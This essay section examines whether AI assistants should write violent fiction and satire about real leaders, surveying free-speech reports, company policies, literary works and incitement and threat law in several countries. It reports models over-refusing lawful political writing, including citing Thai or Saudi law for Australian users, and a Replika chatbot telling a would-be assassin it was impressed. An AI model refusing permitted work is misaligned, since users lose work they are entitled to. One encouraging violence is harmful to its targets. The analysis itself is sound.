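Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting public order or other people's reputations. Article 20 requires states to prohibit some kinds of incitement to hatred.

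The treaty binds governments, not software companies. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a February 2024 report by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, concedes this but still uses both articles as a benchmark for chatbots. UN principles on business and human rights connect the treaty to companies by giving every company a responsibility to respect these rights, though no court enforces that responsibility.

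The Oversight Board, a panel of experts that rules on Meta's moderation decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust, has applied the same reasoning to AI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, argues that political speech receives "particularly high" protection, even when it attacks leaders harshly. In its rulings on Meta, the Board protected an Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, because Iranians often use it to mean "down with Khamenei". It also protected a post telling a Japanese prime minister to drop dead, which it read as a figure of speech. But it wanted Meta to remove posts supporting the 2024 riots in Britain. In the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*, Board member Paolo Carozza drew the line at speech likely to lead directly to physical attacks.

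The Board's other argument is about *foundation models*, which are models that many products can be built on. The same model may power its maker's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a small developer's creative writing app. If training makes the model tend to refuse political satire, all of these products can have the same tendency, whereas a newspaper editor who turns down a poem affects only one newspaper. The small developer may find the tendency hard to undo or may never notice it.

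This is a good argument against restrictive training but a weaker one against restrictive apps. Anthropic's public-figures clause applies only to its own apps, while OpenAI's root-level rule on extremism applies to every product built on its models.

The Board's researchers asked ten models for material about political violence, and the models declined more than nine in ten of those requests. The Board doesn't call these refusals rights violations or say that assistants must write violent satire. Its complaint is that the models wrote peaceful criticism of some governments more readily than of others.

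Applying Article 19's test of necessity to a company's rules shows roughly where the argument leads. A rule against helping someone threaten a minister protects her safety and stops little else. A rule against all fiction about ministers probably fails the test, because it stops limericks as well as threats. Whether a rule against persuasive monologues by killers passes depends on whether such texts make violence more likely.

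The human-rights argument condemns some laws, so it also doesn't quite support writing "whatever the law allows". According to UNESCO figures that the Board cites, 160 countries still treat defamation as a crime, and Thailand actively punishes insults to its king. Someone who relies on Article 19 would want an assistant to write a rude poem about the king even in Thailand, where a person who relies on the law alone would have to accept a refusal.

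### What the free-speech groups argue

*Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that the First Amendment should protect AI output because the engineers who build a model and the people who prompt it practise a craft, much as writers, directors and journalists do. Its main example is a letter from Missouri's attorney general, who threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. An official who can demand a different ranking could presumably also demand the removal of a satirical poem.

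FIRE's argument protects a company whether it writes the poem or declines. If building a model is like editing a magazine, the government can't force the editor to print anything. So FIRE gives a strong reason to keep officials out of the decision, but very little reason for Anthropic or OpenAI to decide one way or the other. FIRE also fears that users will give up a useful tool rather than risk a visit from the police after one of OpenAI's reviews. That worry applies directly to novelists, who might well hesitate to use the tool to research a gunman.

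Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), writing for The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, criticise the AI companies themselves. They argue that models which refuse lawful topics or favour certain viewpoints can entrench unstated limits on acceptable debate. Hundreds of millions of people now use these models to write and look things up, so routine refusals have effects well beyond individual conversations.

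Researchers sent eight models 512 lawful but controversial prompts, 64 to each, and found fewer refusals than in a similar exercise in 2024. Seven of the eight were more likely to write an abstract argument than a social media post. This is discouraging for satirists, whose work more closely resembles a social media post.

These researchers call safeguards against inciting violence "natural and necessary" and ask only that companies define them clearly and keep them proportionate. They also accept strict controls on narrow-purpose chatbots, such as those for customer service. They would probably accept a homework helper declining the satirical poem, but not a general-purpose assistant declining it without a clear reason.

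### Grok's rules

In its acceptable use policy of 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026), the company behind Grok, aims to "maximize your control" over how you use the service, within the law and the bounds of safety. Its January 2025 policy had the same wording (xAI, 2025). The company was called xAI until July 2026, when it became SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026), and it later took its current name.

The company's account of its training is consistent with this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, without refusing too many that are merely controversial. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) changes the test to clear intent to cause severe harm or engage in crime, and adds that system prompts steer the model away from refusing harmless or hypothetical discussions. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon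 processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has since released Grok 4.7, so the wording may have changed again.

A test of intent suits fiction. Under that test, a model has no reason to refuse a comedian who asks for a scene in which a prime minister dies under a statue of himself, because the request shows no intention of committing a crime. In practice Grok is more cautious than the test suggests, since the Grok model in the Oversight Board's study declined most requests for violent political material.

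The usage policy is also stricter than the law in places. It forbids promoting critical harm to human life, including "pro-terrorist activities", with no exception for fiction or satire. It also forbids portraying a person in a "false light", in addition to defamation, which the law already covers. In some American states, people can sue over a misleading and highly offensive portrayal even if it doesn't damage their reputation. But Texas law governs the company's consumer terms, and the Texas Supreme Court refused to recognise such claims in 1994, so the policy forbids something that the company's chosen law does not. Satire puts nearly everyone it portrays in a false light, and a literal reader of the policy could object to the statue poem.

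Users who have this freedom also take on legal risk. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, users own their output and are responsible for it. They also agree to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims over how they use it. An author who publishes a libellous thriller written with Grok might therefore have to pay the company's lawyers as well as their own.

### Stories that imagine killing real leaders

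The artistic case for this view rests on what writers have already done with the freedom. Five works from the past half-century imagine violence against a real leader:

| Work | Leader | Alive at publication? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick Forsyth, *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) | Charles de Gaulle | No, he had died seven months earlier | The assassin misses |
| Nicholson Baker, *Checkpoint* (2004) | George W. Bush | Yes | A man talks about killing him |
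| Gabriel Range, *Death of a President* (2006) | George W. Bush | Yes | A sniper kills him |
| Hilary Mantel, "The Assassination of Margaret Thatcher" (2014) | Margaret Thatcher | No, she had died the year before | The story ends with the gunman at the window |
| Zoë Sharp, "How It Ends" (2018) | A president, in a set of stories about Donald Trump | Yes | The gun misfires, and a Secret Service agent offers his own |

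Forsyth wrote *The Day of the Jackal* while de Gaulle was still alive, and several publishers turned it down, partly because every reader would know that nobody had assassinated de Gaulle. The suspense comes from how the killer gets a rifle, a disguise and a false passport. Real criminals later copied his method of getting the passport, which used a dead child's birth certificate. A rule about names or tone would not have prevented that, but a rule against practical instructions might have.

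*Checkpoint* consists entirely of dialogue between two old friends in a Washington hotel room. Jay says he is going to kill Bush over the Iraq war, and Ben spends most of the book trying to talk him out of it. Jay's proposed weapons include flying saws and a giant ball of depleted uranium, so the reader learns much more about his despair than about assassination. In the *New York Times*, the critic Leon Wieseltier called it a "scummy little book". Knopf published it shortly before the 2004 Republican convention, and Bush won a second term.

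The film *Death of a President* began as a script, which is the sort of thing people now ask assistants to write. It imitates a television documentary made after a sniper shoots George W. Bush in Chicago. Most of it concerns the investigation. The authorities convict a Syrian-born man on weak evidence, and Congress expands the government's powers. Hillary Clinton called the film "despicable", and two large American cinema chains refused to show it. Critics at the Toronto film festival gave it a prize. The director, Gabriel Range, could have invented a president, but much of the film's force comes from real footage and viewers' existing opinions about Bush's policies.

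In 1983, Mantel saw Thatcher from the window of her flat in Windsor, and she took about thirty years to finish the story she based on it. In the story, a woman lets in a man she thinks is a plumber. He is a gunman who wants to shoot Thatcher from the woman's window, and she makes him tea and shows him a way out of the building. The *Daily Telegraph* bought the story but decided not to run it, and the *Guardian* published it instead. Lord Bell, a former adviser to Thatcher, said the police should investigate Mantel. Mantel replied that this was more than she could have hoped for, because it exposed her critics to ridicule.

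Sharp's story was one of five that the *New York Times Book Review* commissioned from thriller writers in October 2018. It appeared the same week someone mailed pipe bombs to prominent critics of Trump, and conservative commentators attacked the paper for running it. Few people would think it as good as Mantel's story, but if the right covered only good fiction, someone would have to decide which fiction is good.

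Under a rule against fiction about living public figures, an assistant couldn't have helped with Baker's, Range's or Sharp's work, or with Forsyth's first draft. It could have helped Mantel, but only after Thatcher's death. A rule based on how the work treats violence gives better results for Baker and Range, whose work leaves little doubt that killing Bush would be a disaster. Mantel's story is harder to judge because her narrator helps the gunman and nobody in the flat argues for Thatcher's life, which a careless grader could take for endorsement. A rule that follows the law would let an assistant help with all five works, none of which led to a prosecution.

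But all five authors wrote without an assistant, so it would be an exaggeration to say that refusals put this kind of literature at risk. Refusals matter more for writers who depend on the tools, such as those working in a second language or screenwriters whose software has a built-in assistant.

### Journalism and teaching

A reporter with hundreds of pages of testimony about an attack might ask an assistant to draft the last minute before the first shot as a scene. Changing the names would make the draft useless, so a rule against writing about real people doesn't suit this request. Lawfulness is also a poor test, because the assistant might fill a gap in the testimony by inventing what a bodyguard was thinking. That would be acceptable in a novel, but a newspaper could fire a reporter for it. The reporter needs an assistant that sticks to the record and marks any gaps.

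Writers of documentary drama have more freedom, since their audiences expect them to invent private conversations, but they too need to use real names. A satirical columnist might want a mock news report in which a president dies of excessive applause at his own rally. In both cases the assistant produces only a draft, which an editor and perhaps a lawyer will read before the public does. Supporters of this view think those people are better placed than a model to decide what to release.

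A teacher may want a recruiting speech for an invented movement to show a class how propaganda works, so that students can pick out the flattery, the imaginary enemy and the false choice between violence and surrender. OpenAI's rules allow a line of real propaganda with commentary, whereas a rule that follows the law would usually allow the whole speech. However, a student could replace the invented movement with a real one and post the result. If the assistant refuses, the teacher can teach much the same lesson with historical posters and speeches, though it may take longer to prepare.

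### Objections and replies

One objection to this view is that the law tolerates cruel fiction partly because so many other things restrain it, and an assistant removes several of them at once. Mantel spent decades on one short story and put her name to it, and editors at two newspapers read it and reached opposite decisions. An assistant could produce a thousand versions of that story in a morning, and someone could post one anonymously without any editor reading it.

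Supporters can reply that a text does little harm until people read it, and an assistant normally shows it only to the user who asked. Websites and publishers still decide what to circulate. A company can also look for patterns of use, and four hundred poems in a week about the death of the same minister would be a reason to review the account, even if each poem is lawful. That is a fair answer, but finding such patterns requires the company to monitor what its users write, which is what FIRE was worried about.

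Conflicting laws create a harder problem. SpaceXSI's policy forbids content that is illegal in "the relevant jurisdiction" but doesn't specify which one applies when a user in Australia writes about the king of Thailand. If a company follows the strictest law everywhere, the most repressive government sets the rules for everyone. The Oversight Board saw signs of something similar when models hosted mainly in the United States cited Thai or Saudi law as a reason not to write protest flyers requested from Australia. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* quotes Carozza calling this "censorship by proxy that goes across borders". The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable, but the flyers were lawful in Australia.

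The usual reply is that an assistant should apply the law of the user's own country. Social media companies have long blocked posts in one country and left them up elsewhere, and the Board wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which restriction it was. Applying local law works fairly well when a ban is clear, but many laws on speech are not clear. Whether a story defames someone can depend on facts that a court takes months to establish, and whether a speech incites violence can depend on who hears it. A model has a few seconds and usually only the user's account. Following the law therefore takes at least as much judgement as deciding whether a monologue glorifies its speaker. One advantage of following the law is that courts publish their reasons and people can appeal.

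Finally, a company may have its own standards. Few people would say the *Telegraph* violated Mantel's rights by declining to publish her story, so it is hard to see why Anthropic would violate a comedian's by declining to help with a sketch. Standards can also be good business. Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX warned investors about Grok's more permissive modes as it prepared to go public. It also mentions an episode in which Grok repeated antisemitic tropes. Children are another reason for caution, since Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that Grok had few ways to tell whether a user was a teenager.

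The concern about children supports different rules by age, not strict rules for adults. On the *Telegraph*, supporters can reply that Mantel had dozens of other publishers to try, whereas only a handful of companies make the leading models. That reply is only partly convincing, because a comedian can try Grok if Claude refuses, or run a downloaded model at home. The reply would be much stronger if all the leading companies adopted the same restriction, and it is strongest for writers who can't choose the model inside the software they use.

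### The four requests under this view

The assistant would write the historical scene, with or without Booth as the narrator, because Lincoln is dead and can't be libeled, and a murderer's boasting in a novel isn't incitement.

In most democracies, an assistant that followed this view would also write the satirical poem with the falling statue. In a country that punishes insults to its ruler, supporters who base the view on human rights would still want the poem written, but those who base it on local law would not. The version with the hotel and the date could also be lawful if it is obviously a joke, but a model can't easily tell whether it is. Most supporters would probably let the assistant decline that version, since losing one detail would matter little to the comedian.

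This view and a rule based on how a story treats violence differ most over the gunman's monologue. Under this view, the assistant would write the persuasive version as well as the confused one, using the gunman's real name, unless the law in the user's country treats it as glorification. Both rules ignore timing, so supporters have to rely on the decency of writers and publishers to spare grieving families. Even SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, may not go this far, since its policy might rule out the persuasive version as promoting terrorism.

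Although this is the most permissive of the three views, its supporters have reservations about the invented plot because they accept defamation law as a limit. An assistant that followed the law closely might write the gloating monologue and then ask the thriller writer to change the minister's name.

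## When a violent story becomes a crime

In the United States, a story is almost never illegal just because it makes political murder look attractive. It can be a crime mainly if it also calls for immediate violence or threatens a real person. Several European countries also punish praise for terrorism, so a fictional gunman's monologue that is legal in Ohio could prompt a police visit in Paris. Anyone who wants AI assistants to write whatever the law allows therefore has to specify which country's law they mean.

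### Incitement in the United States

The American test for incitement comes from a case about a Ku Klux Klan rally on an Ohio farm. The Klan leader, Clarence Brandenburg, said in front of a television crew that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may forbid people to advocate violence only if their words are directed at producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it.

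Prosecutors therefore have to prove intent, imminence and likelihood, and with a novel they usually can't prove any of them. The author intends to hold readers' interest, they read the book at home over a couple of weeks, and almost none of them commit violence afterwards. The persuasive version of the gunman's monologue would normally be lawful too, even if its author sincerely admires the gunman. The Court distinguished between teaching that violence is morally necessary, which the Constitution protects, and preparing a group to carry it out.

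In a concurring opinion, Justice William Douglas quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "every idea is an incitement". Holmes thought the only difference between an opinion and an incitement in the narrower sense was the speaker's enthusiasm for the result. Fiction makes that enthusiasm hard to measure, because it may belong to the character rather than the author. For example, a novelist who is appalled by John Wilkes Booth may still portray him as delighted with himself.

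The version of the satirical poem that includes the hotel and the date comes closest to incitement, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving imminence. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an anti-war protester who said the crowd would take the street later, because this was at most a call to break the law at some indefinite time. The poem's date, next Friday, is definite, but it leaves several days for a reader to calm down or the police to step in. Solicitation, or asking someone to commit a particular crime, might be an easier charge because the First Amendment doesn't protect it, even if the crime is weeks away. The prosecutor would still have to show that the poet seriously wanted someone to commit the crime.

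Victims have also sued storytellers. In 1995 a young couple who had repeatedly watched Oliver Stone's film *Natural Born Killers* went on a crime spree and shot a Louisiana shop assistant, Patsy Byers, who sued Stone and the studio. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 1998 because the suit alleged that Stone and the studio intended viewers to copy the crimes. A judge dismissed it in 2001 because there was no evidence of that intent, which would probably be hard to prove without a document stating it.

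Practical instructions are a greater legal risk for a publisher. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) describes the case of James Perry, who murdered three people in 1993 after following at least 20 instructions from *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a book reportedly first written as a novel. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit, and Paladin then paid millions of dollars to settle. Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant criminals to use the book, and the judges thought there would almost never be evidence of such intent against ordinary entertainment. None of the four sample requests asks for instructions, but a thriller with working directions for making a silencer would be easier to attack in court than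 one that describes the silencer vaguely.

### Threats against leaders and other real people

English law once punished people for little more than imagining a king's death. In his concurring opinion in *Watts v. United States* (1969), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Douglas gave a history of the offence and repeated a story about Walter Walker, who kept an inn called the Crown in the fifteenth century. Walker promised to make his son heir to the Crown, meaning the inn. A court convicted him of imagining the death of the king, and he was executed.

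Section 871 of the US federal criminal code covers threats to kill, kidnap or injure the president, the vice president and a few others in line for the presidency. The maximum sentence is five years, according to govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A companion law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Threats against former Presidents and certain other persons*, covers threats against former presidents, major candidates and close relatives. Prosecutions are fairly rare. TRAC's *Threats against President and successors to the Presidency*, which compiles federal court data, lists 27 prosecutions and 18 convictions in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to May.

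The defendant in *Watts* was an 18-year-old at a rally by the Washington Monument in 1966. He told a discussion group that he would not report for the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was "L.B.J.", President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him under section 871. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling his remark crude political hyperbole. It pointed out that he was speaking in a political debate, that his statement depended on his joining the army, which he had vowed never to do, and that the crowd laughed.

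All of this favours the satirist. A poem about a president crushed by his own statue is political, depends on an impossible event and may make people laugh. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, *Threats Against The President And Successors To The Presidency*, likewise states that words a reasonable person would take as hyperbole, idle talk or jest are not threats under section 871.

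*Watts* did not settle what a speaker must have been thinking for a threat to be a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court settled that for other threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled concerts. Colorado's courts convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, whether or not he realised it.

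The Supreme Court sent the case back and set a two-part test. The words must convey to the recipient that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The speaker must also have been at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. The Court required recklessness to protect people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a mistaken prosecution. It requires more than recklessness in incitement cases because incitement is so close to legitimate political advocacy.

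The recklessness standard leaves a careful author a lot of freedom, but "I was only joking" is not a complete defence. Suppose the comedian shows a friend the poem with the hotel and the date, and the friend says that the leader really is staying there and that his guards will take the poem seriously. If the comedian then emails it to the leader's office, a prosecutor could argue that he knew the risk and ignored it. A case over the falling statue would fail the first part of the test, whatever the comedian was thinking.

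Lower courts are still adjusting to these rulings. The Ninth Circuit's *Threats Against the President* explains that a committee of judges withdrew its model jury instruction on section 871 after an earlier Supreme Court case held that a reasonable listener's reaction was not enough to convict under a related law.

### A poem, a story and a rap

Three American prosecutions show how judges apply these ideas to creative work. The defendants were a schoolboy, a university student and a rapper, and only the rapper lost.

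In March 2001, eleven days after a fatal school shooting in Santee, California, a 15-year-old who had recently changed schools handed some poems to classmates. The narrator of one, labelled "Dark Poetry", said he could be the next student to bring guns to school and kill people. A girl who read it left the campus in fear, and another cried when she read her copy in the vice-principal's office. A juvenile court found that the boy had made criminal threats and ordered 100 days in juvenile hall.

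The Supreme Court of California, in *In re George T.* (2004), reversed this. State law requires a threat to be so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate and specific that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of violence. The poem named no victim, and its narrator said what he *could* do, not what he *would* do. The circumstances didn't resolve the ambiguity, since the boy had no quarrel with the girls and made no menacing gesture. Writers including J.M. Coetzee and Neil Gaiman asked the court to adopt a strong presumption that poems are not threats. The court declined, and wrote a short "roses are red" verse containing a death threat to show why.

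In January 1995 Jake Baker, a student at the University of Michigan, used an internet forum to post a story about the torture, rape and murder of a woman with the same name as one of his classmates. The FBI arrested him, and he spent about a month in custody. The original complaint quoted the story, but the later indictment left it out and relied on private emails in which Baker and a man calling himself Arthur Gonda discussed hurting women and girls.

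Judge Avern Cohn of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the charges in *United States of America v. Jake Baker and Arthur Gonda*. The emails expressed desires and discussed methods, but he found that they did not clearly state an intention to act soon against an identifiable person. He called the story "a rather savage and tasteless piece of fiction" and thought the university should have handled the matter itself.

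In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), which used Baker's legal name, the Sixth Circuit agreed with the lower court by two votes to one, but on different grounds. It held that a message is a threat under the federal statute only if a reasonable person would also see it as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. Baker and Gonda were trying to please each other. The dissenting judge objected that Congress had not put that requirement in the law, and the definition in *Counterman* doesn't include it either. Neither court had to decide whether the story was a crime, although people often cite the case as protection for violent fiction about real people.

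Pittsburgh police stopped Jamal Knox's car in 2012 and found heroin, cash and a loaded, stolen gun. While he and a friend awaited trial, they recorded a song that named two officers who were due to testify against them. Knox rapped over the sounds of sirens and gunfire that he knew when the officers' shift ended and would attack them where they slept. One officer cited the song as a reason for leaving the force and moving away, and the other received a security detail. A judge convicted Knox of making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses.

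In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld Knox's convictions. It accepted that rappers adopt personas and that violent lyrics are often not meant literally. But it thought the personal details in this song contradicted any claim that it was fiction, and it refused to give a whole musical genre immunity. The decision came before *Counterman*, but the trial judge had found that Knox meant to frighten the officers, which is more than the recklessness *Counterman* requires.

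| Case | Did the text name a real person? | What connected it to them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *George T.* | No | Two classmates read it | Not a threat |
| *Alkhabaz* | The story did | Baker knew her from university | Charges dismissed, with the story no longer part of them |
| *Knox* | Yes, two officers | They had arrested him and were about to testify | Guilty |

The use of a real name does little by itself to explain when a violent story becomes a crime. Baker posted a story that used a classmate's name, but prosecutors left it out of the final charges. Knox lost because the officers' names came with a grievance, a pending trial and a claim to know their working hours, and because the judge found that he intended the song to reach them.

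An assistant asked to write Knox's lyrics would see the officers' names and the threat to attack them at home, which is enough reason to decline. It would not know about the trial unless he mentioned it. The same song with two invented officers would be unremarkable, and a model that treated all violent rap as a threat would make the mistake the Pennsylvania court tried to avoid.

### Glorification in Britain and the European Union

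British law can punish a text that threatens nobody and calls for no particular act. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* covers public statements that a reasonable person would probably understand as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026). The original test was how members of the statement's actual audience would understand it. Under the newer wording, a jury cannot convict an author merely because a few unusually suggestible readers misunderstood him.

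Glorification, which the Act defines as any form of praise or celebration, counts as indirect encouragement only if readers could infer that they should copy the conduct in present circumstances. Prosecutors must show that the person who published the statement intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about it. They don't have to show that an attack was imminent or likely, or that anyone felt encouraged.

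The *Terrorism Act 2006* has no exception for art, but it has a defence that can protect fiction writers. A defendant who was merely reckless can argue that the statement did not express his own views or have his endorsement, and that this was clear in the circumstances. It is fairly clear when a gunman's monologue appears under the author's name in a collection of short stories on other subjects, but not when the same text is posted without comment to a forum for the gunman's admirers. A separate offence in the Act covers people who distribute terrorist publications, so a website or bookseller could also be prosecuted.

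Section 1 applies only to terrorism and some related offences. British law generally defines terrorism as serious violence, or something comparable, meant both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Section 1 may not cover praise for a man who shot a mayor over a planning dispute. Whether a monologue is an offence could therefore depend on the gunman's motive, which may not be known for months after the attack.

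The offence may change soon. The government has asked the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to examine it, and the reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) cover how well the offence works online and why some arrests don't lead to prosecution.

Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* is based on a Council of Europe treaty that requires states to punish public provocation to commit terrorism, according to the Act's official notes. Similarly, Article 5 of EU Directive 2017/541 requires member states to punish anyone who distributes a message to the public with the intent to incite terrorism, if the message advocates terrorism directly or indirectly and creates a danger that someone will commit it. The article gives glorification as an example of indirect advocacy.

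The Directive is narrower than the British offence because it requires both intent and actual danger. But it sets a minimum, and some countries go further. France punishes public praise for terrorism with up to five years in prison, or seven if the praise appears online, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it created a danger.

Spain has applied its law to jokes about a killing decades earlier. In 1973 the Basque separatist group ETA blew up the car of the prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, throwing it over a building. A student, Cassandra Vera, tweeted a string of jokes that treated the explosion as a space launch. A court gave her a one-year suspended sentence in 2017 for humiliating victims of terrorism. Spain's Supreme Court acquitted her the next year, partly because the attack was so old and the jokes so familiar. The jokes resemble the poem about the statue, but they were about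 a real person's death.

Under Regulation 2021/784, the EU's law on terrorist content online, hosting services must remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an official order. Material published for artistic, journalistic, educational or research purposes is exempt, but the authorities have to assess its true purpose, so labelling a manifesto "a short story" doesn't exempt it. The exemption applies only to removal orders, so a French writer could in principle keep her story online under the Regulation and still face prosecution for it under French law.

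### How the Strasbourg court treats poems, novels and cartoons

Writers who lose in their national courts can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether a conviction violated their freedom of expression. Three of its judgments matter most for fiction.

In *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a psychologist of Kurdish origin who had published poems about a Kurdish rebellion. Some of the poems called for sacrifice and attacked the Turkish state in violent terms, and a security court had sent him to prison for more than a year. The European Court agreed that some passages, taken literally, might call readers to violence. But it ruled by twelve votes to five that Turkey had violated his rights, because poetry relies on metaphor and appeals to a small audience. It read the poems as an expression of deep distress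 at a difficult political situation and considered the sentence severe.

*Alınak v. Turkey* (2005) extended this to a novel. Mahmut Alınak, a former member of parliament, based the book on real events and described security forces torturing villagers. A Turkish court ordered the book seized for inciting hatred. The Strasbourg judges accepted that its details might make readers very hostile to the authorities, but again gave weight to the fact that the book was fiction and that novels reach fewer people than the mass media.

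On 11 September 2001, the cartoonist Denis Leroy drew the collapse of the twin towers, with a caption that parodied an advertising slogan and said that everyone had dreamed of it and Hamas had done it. A Basque weekly in France printed the drawing two days later, and a French court fined him €1,500 for complicity in condoning terrorism. Leroy argued that he was criticising American power, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him in *Leroy v. France* (2008). It thought the caption expressed approval of the killers and demeaned the victims. It also counted the timing and the political tension in the Basque region against him, and considered the fine modest.

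Leroy's medium was a cartoon, but the objections were mainly to its words and would have applied equally to a poem with the same message. The cases differ mainly in approval of the violence and in timing. Karataş and Alınak wrote from the side of people who had suffered violence, about events that were years old, whereas Leroy celebrated a massacre while rescuers were still searching the rubble.

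The court's reasoning about small audiences is weaker now that a poem can reach more people in an afternoon than a Turkish newspaper did in 1991, and anyone can screenshot its most violent stanza without the rest. An author who relies on *Karataş* would be safer with a printed collection than with a viral post. In *Leroy*, the court allowed France to punish such work but did not require other countries to do so, and the same cartoon would have been lawful in the United States.

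### When a model writes the words

All these offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and no legal system treats a language model as a person. This usually makes little difference when a user publishes generated text, because someone can be guilty of sending a threat they didn't write. Knox would have been just as guilty if he had asked an assistant for his lyrics, recorded them and meant the officers to hear them.

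The law is harder to apply when the model adds the dangerous part. Suppose the comedian asks for a topical poem about the leader's death, and an assistant with web search includes the hotel where the leader is staying on Friday. If the comedian posts the poem without recognising the hotel, he hasn't consciously disregarded the risk it creates. The assistant had the information but no state of mind that a court would recognise, and nobody at the company has seen the poem. The poem may frighten the leader's guards as much as a real threat would, even though nobody is guilty of making one.

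Most generated stories never become crimes, because only the user sees them. A private draft intimidates nobody, and an answer to one person is probably not a statement to the public under section 1. A private draft can still be used as evidence, however. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that later destroyed much of Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles. He denied the charge. The evidence they cited included a picture of people fleeing a burning forest, which he had asked ChatGPT to make months before the fire. A novelist with an innocent search history has little to fear from this, but a jury would see a request for a gunman's monologue differently if the user later bought a rifle.

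The law is less settled on whether the *company* can be liable for incitement. The argument against liability is that *Brandenburg* requires words aimed at imminent violence, and a company that trains its model to avoid encouraging crime plainly has no such aim. The other two requirements, that the violence be imminent and likely, would be easier to meet than they are for a novel. An assistant talks to one person in real time, and it may urge him on just after he has said that he is outside the minister's house with a gun. A prosecutor would still need to show that a human being had the necessary intent to incite violence, or at least that the company sold its product for that purpose, as Paladin conceded it had with *Hit Man*.

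On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years, and nobody prosecuted the app's maker. Jonathan Hall, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in 2024 that only human beings can commit terrorism offences and that it was hard to say who could be legally responsible for a chatbot's encouragement of terrorism.

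Victims' families in the United States have mostly brought civil claims, arguing that the product was defective or the company careless. McHugh counts at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which people have cited a chatbot as a cause or contributing factor. Some AI companies have replied that their models' outputs are legally speech. If courts agree, a family whose relative died in an attack would probably have to prove incitement, which is close to impossible for a short story. If courts disagree, carelessness might be enough, and a company could owe damages for a monologue if it should have known that the text would affect an unstable user.

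In an early ruling in May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies proceed. The company's chatbot had played a *Game of Thrones* character in long conversations with a 14-year-old boy who then killed himself. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. Although the case was about suicide, the question matters directly to novelists because such roleplay is fiction.

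Conway questioned whether words that a statistical program strings together express anything. One answer is that readers have a right to read a poem whoever or whatever wrote it. Another, which is roughly what FIRE argues, is that the company's engineers shape the output through training. But a company that uses the second answer to claim a model's words as its own expression will find it harder to disown the ones that encourage a crime.

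### Which of the four requests are at risk

The table covers publication by the user, and only the offences in this section.

| Request | United States | United Kingdom | France and similar countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical scene | Almost none | Very low, unless it urges readers to do the same now | Low, but higher for recent terrorism with living victims |
| Satirical poem, falling statue | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
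| Satirical poem, hotel and date | Possible threat or solicitation | Possible threat or encouragement of terrorism | Possible threat or provocation |
| Gunman's monologue | Low | Moderate if it is persuasive and nothing shows that the author disagrees | Highest, especially in the days after an attack |
| Invented plot | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The country matters most for the monologue request. In the United States, an author could publish even the persuasive version on the day of the funeral. In Britain, they should make it obvious that the gunman doesn't speak for them, and in France they would also be wise to wait. An assistant that follows the author's local law would need to be told where they plan to publish, which they may not have decided.

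The poem with the hotel and the date is risky everywhere, and removing those details solves the problem. The invented plot, in which a minister secretly orders a bombing, neither threatens her nor praises the bombing, so these laws give her little help and she would have to sue for defamation.

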